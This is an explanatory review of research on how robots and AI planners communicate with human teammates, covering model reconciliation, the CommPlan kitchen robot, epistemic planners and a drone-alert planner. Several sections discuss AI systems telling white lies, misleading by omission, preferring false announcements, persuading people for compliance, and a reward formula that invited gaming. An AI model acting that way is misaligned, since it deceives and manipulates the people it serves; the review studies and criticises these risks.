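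One result also weakens the case for the white lie. The researchers offered a true explanation about as short as the lie, that the left and right sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. The rescuer hadn't thought of this when she chose her route, but only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected to the explanation, and more than half approved.

### Should a robot teammate tell white lies?

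The case for white lies is strongest in an emergency. Radio time and attention are scarce, people may die if help is delayed, and both teammates want the same outcome. The robot may also have better information than its human teammate. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where some doctors have argued for keeping bad news from patients because it might slow their recovery, and where a placebo can relieve symptoms because the patient believes in it.

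However, a lie told to shorten an explanation can do harm later, since the teammate will keep using her altered mental model for other decisions. If she thinks the door on the left is blocked, she may not try it when she needs to reach a victim or get out of the building. The search for a short explanation doesn't account for this because it checks only whether the current plan looks optimal.

A robot that tells a well-meant lie also has to be right about the consequences. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a faulty sensor or an overlooked factor could make the lie backfire, and that people may judge the robot more harshly for this than for an honest mistake. They add that lies may be harder to compute than true explanations, because the possible changes are no longer limited to the differences between the robot's model and the user's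 picture of it.

White lies also erode the trust they depend on. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of cumulative harm, in which each deception may seem harmless but the practice gradually undermines confidence in doctors. A robot's explanations could lose credibility in the same way, just as frequent false alarms give nurses reason to doubt true ones. The medical comparison is also a weaker defense of lying than it used to be, because support for deceiving patients has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients.

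For these reasons, designers should require every edit to agree with the robot's own model. The rule has little downside in the rescue example, because the robot could say "several passages are blocked" and give the details later. Explanations that follow the rule can still be false, since the robot's model may be wrong, and they can still sound more certain than the robot's evidence allows.

### What a minimal explanation leaves out

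An explanation can follow this rule and still leave the user with false beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, because they may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. The original paper defends the practice by comparing it to doctors giving patients less detail than they give colleagues and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's.

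Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the user does next. After the minimally complete explanation, Fetch's user still doesn't know that the torso has to be low. If she takes over the controls, she will tuck the arm before moving, which lowers the torso anyway.

The longer, monotonic explanation is more dangerous here. It keeps the robot's plan convincing whatever she learns later, but doesn't make her own plans safe. She learns from it that the torso must be low and that tucking the arm lowers it, but not that the arm itself must be tucked. In her corrected model, crouching with the arm out is as good as tucking it, so the robot's plan still counts as optimal. But if she takes over, she may make the robot crouch with its arm out, which would tip it over.

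A user can also accept a good plan because of a false belief. Suppose a commander thinks rubble blocks a corridor, but the corridor is actually clear and leads to a locked door. The robot's decision to avoid the corridor makes sense to her, so a minimal explanation can leave the corridor out. She may later send a crew to clear rubble that isn't there.

Omissions like these become misleading when the robot can predict that the user will act on the false belief, or when she has reason to think she has heard everything. For false beliefs she is likely to act on, designers could add another test to the search, requiring that any plan that looks best to the user after the explanation also work in the robot's model. In the Fetch example, the single edit about the arm passes this test, but the two-edit explanation fails it. To avoid suggesting that she has heard everything, the robot can tell the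 user that its explanation covers only the current plan and offer the rest on request.

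## CommPlan: a kitchen robot that chooses between silence, telling, asking and requesting

Model reconciliation works best when a robot has time to work out its plan and explanation before it acts. A robot that shares a kitchen with a person has less time, because the best thing to do or say depends on where the person is going next. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, a planner that chooses a robot's movements and messages together, about three times a second.

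In the test task, a person and a robot arm prepare four meals, each consisting of a sandwich and a cup of juice. The person collects ingredients from a pantry, assembles each sandwich at location 1 or 2 and wraps it at location 3 or 4. The robot fills four cups, one at each of these locations. The two can't work at the same location at once, so a poor choice by either leads to waiting or a possible collision. The laboratory version used candy in place of juice and wooden toys as ingredients. The robot stopped if it came within 10 centimetres of the person.

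### Planning around a hidden destination

The robot can see where the person is and which cups are full, but not where she is heading. CommPlan therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions over time when part of the state is hidden. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each result, the reward at each step, and the observations that give clues about the hidden part. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the robot doesn't need a full record of the past.

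The robot cannot directly observe where the person is heading, which may be the pantry or any of the four numbered locations. It keeps a belief state over these five places and updates it as she moves or speaks. It looks for the action with the highest expected total reward. The team loses points for collisions and for every moment the meals are unfinished, and the planner also subtracts a penalty for each message.

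The robot chooses between movements and messages from a single list of 13 actions, six of which are messages. An answer from the person earns no points in itself and is valuable only if it leads to better movements later, so the planner has to look several steps ahead to judge whether a question is worthwhile. The model has about 31 million states and the robot has 0.3 seconds to choose, so it uses a solver that simulates possible futures from the current belief state instead of finding the best action for every state in advance.

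### Telling, asking and requesting

CommPlan has three types of message. The robot can inform the person of its intention ("I am going to location 3"), ask about hers ("Where are you going?") or give a command phrased as a request ("Please make the next sandwich at location 2").

To choose between silence, telling, asking and requesting, the robot needs a user model that predicts what the person will do after each one. The researchers first made 15 recordings of three people doing the task without messages, and labelled where each person was heading. An algorithm learned from 12 of these recordings how people choose their next destination and how they move towards it. They then added the effects of messages by hand. Learning those effects from data would have required a robot that already talked to people, and one that talked badly could have damaged their trust.

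The main quantity they added to the model is compliance, the probability that a person changes her behaviour because of a message. A request to use a particular location works with some probability if she is at the pantry, and has no effect elsewhere because she has no ingredients to take there. If the robot announces where it is going, she avoids that place with a separate probability. The paper gives neither value. It assumes a 90 per cent chance that she answers a question and a 90 per cent chance that the answer the robot hears is correct. It also allows a 1 per cent chance that she volunteers her destination.

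Suppose that the only empty cups are at locations 1 and 2, and that the person is at the pantry and equally likely to go to either. If the robot goes to the same one, the team loses 20 points. A message costs 1 point, and she complies with a request 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ignores it. These numbers are invented, apart from the cost and the two 90 per cent figures. The expected losses are:

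Silence: 0.5 × 20 = 10

Request: 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 3

Question: 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.09 × 20 = 3.8

If the robot asks, 10 per cent of the time she doesn't answer and it has to guess, and 9 per cent of the time it hears the wrong location and goes to hers. The request is therefore the best choice, but if the probability that she complies were below 0.72, the robot should ask instead. If she had already set off and the robot was 95 per cent sure she was going to location 2, it could fill the cup at location 1 with an expected loss of 1. No message could improve on that, so it should stay silent.

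CommPlan used the same hand-set probabilities for everyone. A robot that overestimates someone's compliance will make requests when it should ask questions, and then move as though that person had probably agreed.

### The cost of speaking again

Two messages in quick succession are more disruptive than two spread out, so the cost of a message depends on how long ago the robot last spoke:

cost = a × b^(1 − t/h)

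Here t is the time since the last message and h is the length of the interruption interval, after which the cost stays at its minimum, a. Unhelkar and colleagues set a to 1, b to 15 and h to 3 seconds, so the cost is 15 immediately after a message, about 3.9 after 1.5 seconds and 1 after 3 seconds. They describe b as the maximum cost, but that holds only when a is 1, because the cost starts at a × b.

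In the example, a request made immediately after another message would have an expected loss of 15 + 2 = 17, which is worse than silence. Making the request becomes better than silence after about 0.7 seconds, but by then the person may have started walking, which would make the request unnecessary.

Unlike the interruption cost in Priorities, CommPlan's communication cost doesn't depend on what the person is doing. A four-word question also has the same cost as an eight-word request. Developers can set different costs for different messages, but Unhelkar and colleagues found this harder as the number of messages grew. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the cost of a message is proportional to its estimated length. The agent uses a language model to estimate how likely a situation is and how much an action would help in it, then multiplies the two estimates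 and subtracts the cost.

### Planned messages against silence and fixed rules

Fifteen people recruited at MIT did the task twice with each of three versions of the robot, in random order. One version used CommPlan, one never spoke, and one followed hand-written rules about when to speak.

| Robot | Mean score | Mean task time | Mean number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |
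| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than both of the others. The score does not deduct points for messages, but deducting the minimum of 1 point each would take only about 5 points off a 56-point lead. The differences in task time were not statistically significant. The score combines time with penalties for collisions, and the paper reports only the total, so it is unclear how much of CommPlan's advantage came from safer movement.

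Participants' ratings did not differ significantly either. Unhelkar's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, lists the median ratings for nine statements about teamwork and safety. CommPlan and the silent robot had the same median on all nine. The rule-based robot had the worst score, but its median was one point higher on the statements that it understood the participant's goals and that the participant trusted it to do the right thing at the right time. With 15 people, this difference may be due to chance, but the ratings don't support the idea that people can tell which robot communicates best.

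CommPlan also made mistakes. In one recorded run, it told the person twice that it was going to location 4.

### Why the rules didn't help

The rule-based robot did badly in this experiment even though it spoke less than CommPlan. By contrast, in VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL's CommPlan AI helps robots efficiently collaborate with humans*, Li compared many hand-written policies to "having a coworker who keeps bugging you on Slack".

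A better explanation is that the rule-based robot's speech and movements weren't coordinated. It chose its movements with the same kind of planner as the other robots, but as though it could never speak. It might ask the person to use location 2 and still avoid location 1, because its movement planner didn't account for the chance that she would agree. CommPlan would plan the request and the trip to location 1 together. CommPlan also earned points for doing what it had announced and lost points for failing to. The rule-based robot's movement planner didn't include these rewards and penalties, so the robot could announce one destination and then choose another.

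The rules also didn't account for whether a message would make any difference. The robot asked where the person was going whenever it estimated that no destination was at least 35 per cent likely. But if the last empty cup is at location 4 and she is about to choose between locations 1 and 2, her answer won't change what the robot does next.

The experiment can't show which of these problems mattered most, because the two talking robots differed both in when they spoke and in how they moved. Testing a robot that spoke by the same rules but took its messages into account when moving would help separate the two effects. The paper also reports no statistical test comparing the rule-based robot with the silent one, and their scores varied enough that the 20-point gap may be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that rule-based talking brought no visible benefit.

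*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone planner that asks only questions whose answers could change its route. Suppose a shortcut is usable only if the drone can get past both a fire and a net, and the probability is 0.2 for the fire and 0.8 for the net. Each round of questions carries a penalty of 1, plus 1 for each obstacle it covers. Asking about the net first gives an average penalty of 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, because the drone will usually have to ask about the fire as well. Asking about both at once gives a penalty of 3. Asking about the fire first gives an average of 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4, because the answer will usually rule out the shortcut. In experiments, this method reduced the interaction penalty by 51.9 per cent compared with the baselines, and the drone still completed every task.

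### Speaking when a false belief affects the task

CommPlan assumes that the person can see everything relevant in the kitchen, so it cannot represent her being wrong about it. Epistemic task planners, which plan around what each agent knows, deal with this case. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) gives the example of a person who leaves the kitchen to fetch pasta. While she is away, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on, but not that the water is salted. She thinks she has to wait for the robot to add salt, so neither will act unless the robot tells her it already has.

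Their planner simulates what the person can see from each place and which actions she has witnessed. It treats a false belief as relevant if it changes which actions she thinks she can take or what effects she expects those actions to have. The robot searches for the smallest set of facts that would correct the relevant false beliefs, much as model reconciliation searches for the smallest set of edits. If she had watched the robot add the salt, it would say nothing.

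The researchers tested the planner on two simulated tasks with 512 starting situations each. In 87.5 per cent of these situations, the person and the robot began with different beliefs. The planner always found a workable plan, whereas an earlier version that ignored differences in belief succeeded in 21.8 per cent of cases. About 62 per cent of the new plans included a message. In many of the others, the person could correct her beliefs by looking around. The researchers call their test of relevance myopic because the robot corrects any false belief that changes the person's immediate options, even if acting on that belief would do no harm.

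This planner assumes that the person is always sure of her beliefs. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) allows her to be unsure. In its example, cubes from two tables must go into separate boxes. While the person fetches a white cube from the other table, the robot puts a red one in box 1. If the boxes are transparent, she can see this when she returns, but if they are opaque, she knows only that the red cube is in one of them. The robot can tell her that box 2 is empty or wait for her to ask. If it has another cube to put away, it can also wait until she is back and place that cube in box 1 in front of her, so that she can tell where the first one went. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to movement, adapting a robot's path to what the person can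 see so that she stays informed.

Keeping track of everything a person might think possible takes a lot of computation. The planner needed 14 seconds for a problem with two cubes and opaque boxes, and about three and a half hours for one with three cubes and up to four robot actions that the person might not see. It does this work before the task starts. CommPlan can decide in 0.3 seconds, partly because it doesn't track these beliefs. Neither epistemic planner assigns probabilities to what the person believes, so they can't weigh a small chance of confusion against the downside of speaking. Their results also come from simulations in which people behave as the planners predict.

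### Help that the person can recognise

A robot's useful action may not help a person who doesn't know about it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, therefore require that unrequested help save the person effort and that she be able to recognise the saving. Among plans that meet both requirements, their planner weighs the effort she saves against the time she spends following what the robot does.

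In their example, a rescue commander has to search a floor for a medical kit. The robot knows where it is, puts it in a wagon, shows her the contents and leaves the wagon in room E. If the robot didn't show her the contents, she would have no reason to look in room E first. In one simulated rescue problem, her cost was 15 without help. A plan with 14 steps in total reduced it to 3, and one with 8 steps reduced it to 5. The shorter plan is better if she is in a hurry.

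The researchers ran two online studies in which people saw illustrations of a robot's behaviour with and without one revealing action. When the action was included, 25 of 31 people in one study and 24 of 27 in the other thought the robot was helping, compared with only six in each study when it was left out. This is weak evidence about real teams, because participants were focused on the illustrations and had little else to judge by. The planner assumes that a person notices everything she can see, but a busy commander might miss the wagon.

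The second study also shows that people can recognise help without understanding it. The commander's goal was to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot collected two, told her that rooms A to D were empty, left one kit in room E and took the other away. Nearly everyone in the study recognised this as help, and the paper classes it as hiding unnecessary complexity. But the robot's true statement would lead the commander to believe that she had found every kit, when the robot had one of them.

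### Planning to influence people

A robot that chooses its messages by predicting how people will respond is planning to influence them. Modelling compliance, the probability that a person follows a command, makes this explicit. The idea comes from *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), in which the robot doesn't know each person's compliance in advance and estimates it as they work. Suppose the robot initially treats 0.25 and 0.75 as equally likely values for one person's compliance. If she ignores a command, the lower value becomes three times as likely as the higher one, and her expected compliance falls from 0.5 to 0.375. If she keeps resisting, the robot switches to her way of doing the task.

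The researchers tested this online with 151 people, who chose which way to turn a table that they and a robot were carrying through a door. The worse direction was made to look more convenient. When the robot could only respond by trying to turn the table the other way, 60 per cent of people switched to its choice. When it could also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did. People trusted the robot about equally in both cases. However, the table didn't move while the two disagreed, and participants had little reason to care which way it turned, so compliance may be much lower in real work.

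A third version of the robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The planner includes this sentence to make people more willing to follow the robot, not to inform them about the table. This version persuaded 79 per cent, not significantly more than pushing back alone, and some participants doubted that the sentence was true. The researchers suggest that a more informative reason might work better, such as that the robot can't see the door with its forward camera.

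CommPlan has less room to manipulate people. The robot has six fixed sentences, each of which openly asks for information, states what the robot intends to do or requests an action. The person can refuse a request, and she soon sees whether the robot goes where it said it would. She also shares its goal of finishing the meals. The robot doesn't learn which people are easiest to direct. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that future versions estimate each person's responses separately, which would help the robot avoid pointless requests but would also weaken this last limit.

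The penalty for not following through on an announcement may not prevent false ones. If saying "I am going to location 3" would keep the person away and save more points than the penalty for not going there, the planner would prefer the false announcement. Developers could prevent this by making the robot do what it announces unless safety requires a change.

The planner's score also leaves out the person's preferences. If she likes working at location 1, the robot loses no points for sending her to location 2 as long as the meals are finished sooner. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that negotiates with its partner in free-form language and tries to minimise human effort as well as complete the task. Scoring effort gives a robot some reason not to make requests merely for its own convenience, though a person can still object to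 a request that takes her no extra effort.

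## A drone-alert planner that fits messages to what the operator already knows

CommPlan's robot chose from six fixed sentences, so it could stay silent but couldn't shorten what it said. Das and colleagues' drone-alert planner, released in October 2025 and presented at the autonomous-agents conference AAMAS in May 2026, can also shorten its alerts. To determine when a shorter alert will work, the planner has to predict how the operator will interpret it.

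### How listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out

The prediction comes from the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, in which speakers choose words by simulating how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret those words by reasoning about the speaker. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with a game in which the speaker has to use a single word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square.

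A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who anticipates this will usually call the blue circle "circle", because that word identifies it with certainty. In the model, she chooses words with these probabilities:

probability of a word ∝ exp(α × (log of the chance that the literal listener picks the right object − cost of the word))

The number α sets how consistently she chooses the best word. If α is 1 and all words take the same effort to say, she calls the blue circle "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. She calls the blue square "blue" half the time, since "square" is just as ambiguous. A listener who reasons about how she chooses words will therefore take "blue" to mean the square with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6.

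That calculation assumes the listener had no expectations beforehand. If she already thought the speaker was more than one and a half times as likely to mean the blue circle as the blue square, she would choose the circle instead.

The drone planner arranges these steps differently. It starts with a literal speaker, who picks at random from the messages that apply to a property. The modelled operator reasons back about that speaker, and the planner chooses messages for that operator. *Colors in Context* (2017) describes this as an alternative to starting with a literal listener. When the operator hears message u, the probability she gives to each property p is:

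L(p | u) = S(u | p) × P(p) / (the sum of the same product over all properties)

S(u | p) is the probability that the literal speaker would use message u for property p, and P(p) is how strongly the operator expected an alert about p.

This change removes part of the reasoning in the game. Every property in the drone vocabulary has the same kinds of message: one that names the drone and the problem, one that names only the drone, one that names only the problem, and a beep. The literal speaker is therefore equally likely to say "battery" about any drone's battery, and the operator can use only her expectations to work out which drone it is. She never infers that an alert about a drone she wasn't expecting would have named it. In the game with the coloured objects, such a listener would consider "blue" equally likely to refer to the square or the circle.

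The simpler listener may be realistic enough. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) compared RSA with a listener who uses only literal meanings and prior expectations. A well-known earlier study had found a correlation of 0.99 between RSA's predictions and people's choices, but listeners could identify the object by reasoning about the speaker in only about 17 per cent of its trials. In three online experiments, Sikos and colleagues found that the simpler listener predicted people's choices as well as RSA did. Their participants had no chance to get used to a speaker, though, and an operator who works with the same assistant for weeks might well learn what its short alerts imply.

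### What one word does to the operator's beliefs

Suppose drone 1's battery has become critical, and two operators each think there is a 50 per cent chance that it has. The first operator thinks each of the other three batteries has about a 7 per cent chance of being critical, while the second thinks each has a 50 per cent chance. If they interpret the alert "battery" in proportion to these probabilities, the first operator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it means drone 1 and a 10 per cent chance for each other drone. The second gives each of the four drones a 25 per cent chance.

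The planner treats these probabilities as shares of attention. It then updates each belief as follows:

new belief = attention × truth + (1 − attention) × old belief

Truth is 1 for the property's actual value and 0 for any other value. The operators' beliefs in the true value of drone 1's battery are now:

First operator: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Second operator: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

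"Drone 1 battery" has only one possible meaning, so it would bring both operators to 1, but it takes three time steps instead of two. A beep takes one step and could refer to any of the 24 properties in the simulation, so it helps only an operator who already has a particular problem in mind.

The two operators began equally sure about drone 1, but the short alert works better for the first operator because of what she believes about the other drones. An assistant that recorded only whether each user knew about each fault would give both operators the same alert.

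Das and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing version, in which the operator attends only to an alert's most likely meaning. They rejected it after looking at 12 trials, because the operator learned nothing about the other properties an ambiguous alert might refer to, and this made the planner too cautious in choosing messages.

### Paying for words with time

RSA normally subtracts a penalty for each message, as CommPlan does. Das and colleagues found a fixed penalty hard to set because rewards varied so much between trials. Their planner instead accounts for the time a message takes. During a three-step alert, for example, it can't start another alert, and the modelled operator takes in nothing else.

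Standard RSA also needs someone to choose what the message should be about. For example, the system in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) is given a picture to describe. It drafts captions with a literal speaker, then uses a simulated listener to help find one that distinguishes the picture from another. The drone planner has to choose the subject as well as the words. It does this by calculating the score from the firefighting example at every step and adding up the results:

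total reward = sum over steps of (sum over critical properties of the operator's belief in the true value)

Because the reward accumulates, an alert is worth more if it comes early. Suppose the planner still has to announce an unexpected wind problem, and doing so would raise the operator's belief in it from 0.1 to 1. If the planner first announces "battery" instead of "drone 1 battery", the wind alert can start one step sooner, a gain of 0.9. But the short alert leaves the first operator with a doubt of 0.15, which lowers the reward by that amount at every step and cancels the gain after six steps. The second operator's doubt is 0.375, which cancels the gain in less than three steps. If other alerts are waiting, they also start a step sooner, which increases the gain from the short alert.

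The planner does all of this without separate rules. It goes through every sequence of messages that fits into seven steps, predicts the operator's beliefs at each step, and chooses the sequence with the highest total reward. In a later test with people, Das and colleagues made each step 2.25 seconds long, so seven steps take about 16 seconds.

The planner can choose from 24 full alerts, ten alerts that name only a drone or a problem, a beep, and silence. About 42,000 sequences of these options fill seven steps, and about 3.2 billion would fill 14. Das and colleagues searched every sequence so that they would know the best possible score in each trial, and gave each computing job at least 30 processor cores and 640 gigabytes of memory. A practical system would need a shortcut, and they suggest Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences instead of checking all of them.

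Because the planner penalises only time, an alert carries almost no penalty when nothing else is waiting, however little it tells the operator. The only benefit of silence is that the modelled operator glances around, which the planner represents as a little attention spread evenly over all properties. She never gets annoyed or starts to ignore alerts, so the planner has no reason to limit them to prevent alarm fatigue. Priorities, by contrast, could hold back an alert about an email that wasn't worth an interruption, even when it had nothing else to announce.

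### Four problems in seven steps

One published scenario shows how brevity helps the planner. Drone 1's battery becomes critical at step 1. Drone 2's rotor becomes critical at step 2, followed by its altitude at step 3 and its no-fly-zone status at step 4. The operator has a fairly good idea about the battery and altitude problems but doesn't expect the rotor failure.

Das and colleagues compared the full planner with a basic version that chooses one message at a time and assumes the operator thinks an alert is equally likely to be about any property.

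| Version | Messages, with the steps they occupy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | "Drone 1 battery" (1–3), "Drone 2 altitude" (4–6), beep (7) | 13.74 |
| Full | "Battery" (1–2), "Drone 2 rotor" (3–5), "Altitude" (6–7) | 19.08 |

The basic version uses six of the seven steps for two alerts about problems the operator largely knows about, and it never names the rotor. The full planner shortens those two alerts, which leaves exactly enough time to describe the rotor failure in full.

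If all four problems stay critical until the end, an operator with perfect knowledge throughout would score 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 22. The full planner therefore scores 87 per cent of this maximum, and the basic version 62 per cent.

The full planner never mentions the no-fly zone, but this did little harm because the operator already knew much of what the planner left out. Her knowledge can be inferred from the planner's score. At most 14 points can come from problems it had already announced: 7 from the battery, 5 from the rotor and 2 from the altitude. At least 5.08 points must therefore come from the eight remaining cases, in which a problem was critical at a given step but the planner hadn't yet mentioned it. This means the operator's average belief in the truth was at least 0.63 in those cases.

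### When knowledge and lookahead help most

Das and colleagues tested the planner in 800 simulated trials. Each trial had four drones with six properties each: battery, wind speed, rotor, altitude, distance and no-fly-zone status. Between two and four properties became critical, either at the same time or up to three steps apart. The simulated operators had a 10, 25, 50 or 80 per cent chance of starting with the right belief about each critical property, and they varied in how much they knew about the rest.

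Besides the basic and full versions, the researchers tested one that looked ahead but ignored the operator's expectations, and one that used her expectations but chose each message only for its immediate reward. This let them estimate the effect of looking ahead separately from the effect of using her expectations.

Lookahead and user knowledge each improved total reward without the other, and combining them added only a small extra benefit. In a regression on total reward, the coefficient was 0.31 for lookahead and 0.22 for user knowledge, with a further 0.05 for the combination. Das and colleagues conclude that the planner's effectiveness "depends crucially" on combining the two, which is a stronger claim than these coefficients support.

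The full planner's advantage was greatest when many properties became critical or when they became critical in quick succession, leaving less time for each alert. If problems are few and far apart, even a simple planner can describe each one in full before the next begins.

Accounting for what the operator knew helped more when the operator started with a better idea of the critical properties, because the planner could then leave more out. In one scenario, it used a single beep for the first of four problems, followed by "altitude" and "drone 3 distance". The basic version had time for only two full alerts and earned a reward of 9.65, compared with 12.29 for the version that used operator knowledge. This pattern is also a prediction about operators, but the later test with people found the opposite.

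Of the four versions, the full planner used the highest proportion of ambiguous messages, especially with well-informed operators. It was also the only one whose messages clearly became less specific as the operator's knowledge increased. The versions without lookahead tended to send full alerts, because finishing a message sooner has no benefit when the planner considers only the current message.

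The full planner was also the quickest to raise problems the operator didn't know about. In another scenario, three problems began at once. The basic version described two on drone 1, while the full planner first reported drone 3's altitude and then drone 1's battery. The full planner's reward was 13.47, compared with 8.98 for the basic version.

It was the only version that alerted the operator to unknown problems significantly sooner than to known ones, but it didn't differ significantly in this respect from the version that used the operator's expectations without lookahead. Knowledge of the user accounted for most of the improvement in priorities, while lookahead did more to fit in extra messages.

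### Warning before a value turns critical

Lookahead also lets the planner inform the operator before anything is wrong. In one scenario, four properties become critical at step 3. The basic version sends nothing for two steps, then has time for only one full alert and one short one. The full planner announces drone 4's altitude at step 1, while it is still in the safe range, and describes drone 3's no-fly-zone problem at step 4. It ends with a beep, which is more useful by then because the operator has fewer problems to guess from. The full planner's reward is 11.24, compared with 5.29 for the basic version.

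Das and colleagues call these anticipatory alerts and consider them a strength. But they had rejected another reward formula partly because it also produced early alerts. That formula rewarded changes in the operator's beliefs rather than the accuracy of those beliefs, and they describe the result as gaming.

The update rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a battery is about to fall from 20 to 10 per cent, passing the critical level of 15 per cent, and the operator gives each reading a probability of 0.5. If the planner waits until the battery is at 10 per cent to report the level, her belief in the true reading rises by 0.5. If it reports the level at 20 per cent, she becomes certain of that reading. When the battery then falls to 10 per cent, her belief in the new reading is 0, so a second alert raises it by 1. The planner would receive a larger reward for correcting an outdated belief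 that its own first alert had created.

The formula they adopted removes this incentive, because an outdated belief lowers the reward until the planner corrects it. But under this formula, an early alert helps the modelled operator only if the reading she learns stays roughly the same. Unlike a real operator, she can't work out that a falling battery will soon be lower, so early alerts may be more useful in practice than the simulation suggests.

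Anticipatory alerts may also do more harm. The simulated planner has correct information about which values will become critical, whereas a real one would sometimes be wrong, and each mistaken warning would give the operator more reason to distrust the next one. "Drone 4 battery low" is false if the battery is still in the safe range, but "drone 4 battery falling" may be true. The planner's vocabulary has no separate wording for forecasts, so designers who want anticipatory alerts should add it.

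### What the simulation takes for granted

The results depend on several assumptions that would not hold in a real control room. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the planner has perfect information about the operator's awareness and the future. It is given her starting beliefs, including the false ones, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate them.

Short alerts look safer than they are because the simulated planner knows what will happen. In the earlier example, saying only "battery" gained 0.9 because an unexpected wind problem was certain to follow. If the planner counts the next four steps, the first operator's remaining doubt subtracts 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, so the short alert is worthwhile only if the chance of a second problem is above two-thirds. An assistant may be able to forecast a draining battery this well, but probably not a sudden rotor failure. It would also have to revise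 its plan as events unfolded, while the simulated planner can choose all seven steps at the start.

The vocabulary is another limit, because people had to decide in advance what each message could refer to and how long each would take. This is manageable for 24 properties but much harder for a power grid with thousands of readings. The messages also only point to readings, so the planner can't tell the operator that two faults have the same cause or that she should land drone 2 first. Das and colleagues suggest combining the planner with a language model that writes the messages, though they warn that such models tend to include more detail than the listener needs.

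The planner also gives every critical property equal weight, and Das and colleagues propose several levels of urgency as a next step.

The most important assumption in the 800 trials is that the simulated operators interpret messages exactly as the planner predicts. The full planner checks every possible sequence and picks the one with the highest score for that operator, so simpler versions can't score higher when all are scored on the same operator. The trials therefore can't show that the method works on people, but they do show where its advantage is large and which feature produces it. They compare the planner only with simpler versions of itself, so they don't show how much better it is than a conventional alarm system.

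The simulated operators also don't forget. They keep what they learn at step 1 unless they attend to the property again. Das and colleagues considered an update rule in which old beliefs fade, but left it out because it needed several extra settings that were hard to estimate. Forgetting would change the best plan. If the operator no longer remembers that drone 1's battery was low in the briefing, "battery" becomes ambiguous again, and the planner should name the drone or repeat the alert.

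### Leaving things out without misstating them

A search for the shortest explanation can favour a lie, as the rescue example showed, and CommPlan could in principle benefit from a false announcement. The drone planner has no such option. Its update rule can also be written like this:

new belief in the true value = old belief + attention × (1 − old belief)

The second term is never negative, so no message can reduce the operator's belief in what is true at that moment. Her beliefs can still become less accurate when the world changes.

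This guarantee is stronger than the one in standard RSA. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* explains that RSA models assume a cooperative speaker who says only what is literally true. In the version that Scontras and colleagues describe, the speaker never uses a false word because it gives the literal listener no chance of picking the right object. But a true word can still mislead, because a listener who hears "blue" favours the square even when the speaker means the circle. In the drone planner, an ambiguous alert can waste the operator's attention, but it can't give her a false belief.

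The reason is that the planner treats every message as a prompt to look at a reading. If the first operator hears "battery" and gives some of her attention to drone 3, then in the model she sees drone 3's true battery level. This is reasonable if the readings are on a screen in front of her and she has time to check them. If she acts on the words alone, she may conclude that drone 3's battery is low and land the wrong drone. The guarantee holds for the modeled operator, so a real system can rely on it only if the real operator checks the reading before she acts.

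The planner can also leave a problem unmentioned, as it did with the no-fly zone. In the model, the operator infers nothing in particular from silence, but a real operator may find it reassuring, especially if her assistant has just described another fault in detail. A designer could reduce this risk by displaying a count of unannounced critical problems, which would take no speaking time.

The planner's omissions also depend on which readings its designers define as critical. Readings outside the critical range add nothing to the reward, which gives the planner little incentive to report them, even if the operator might want to know. If a company set the critical battery level at 5 per cent instead of 15 to avoid interrupting deliveries, the planner could leave out a battery reading of 10 per cent without sending a false message.

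## Testing the drone-alert planner on 114 people

The simulated operators always interpreted short alerts as the planner predicted, but people may not. In 2026, Das and colleagues reported an experiment in which 114 people monitored drones with the planner or with an assistant that described every problem in full. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. People understood the short alerts and caught more problems when they used the planner. This improvement probably came more from the planner's choice of what to mention than from its brevity.

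### Twenty scenes and two assistants

Participants watched a grid of 24 numbers that changed every 2.25 seconds, six for each of four delivery drones. In each 17-second scene, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on each one after it became critical. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so they could find a critical value only by reading the numbers or listening to the assistant.

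Before each scene, participants read a briefing about some of the coming problems. The briefings covered 26 of the 35 problems (about 75 per cent) in ten of the scenes and 10 of the 35 (about 30 per cent) in the other ten. Participants then filled in a grid, marking each value "no", "maybe" or "yes" to show whether they expected it to become critical. After the scene, they filled in the grid again and said whether the assistant had been helpful.

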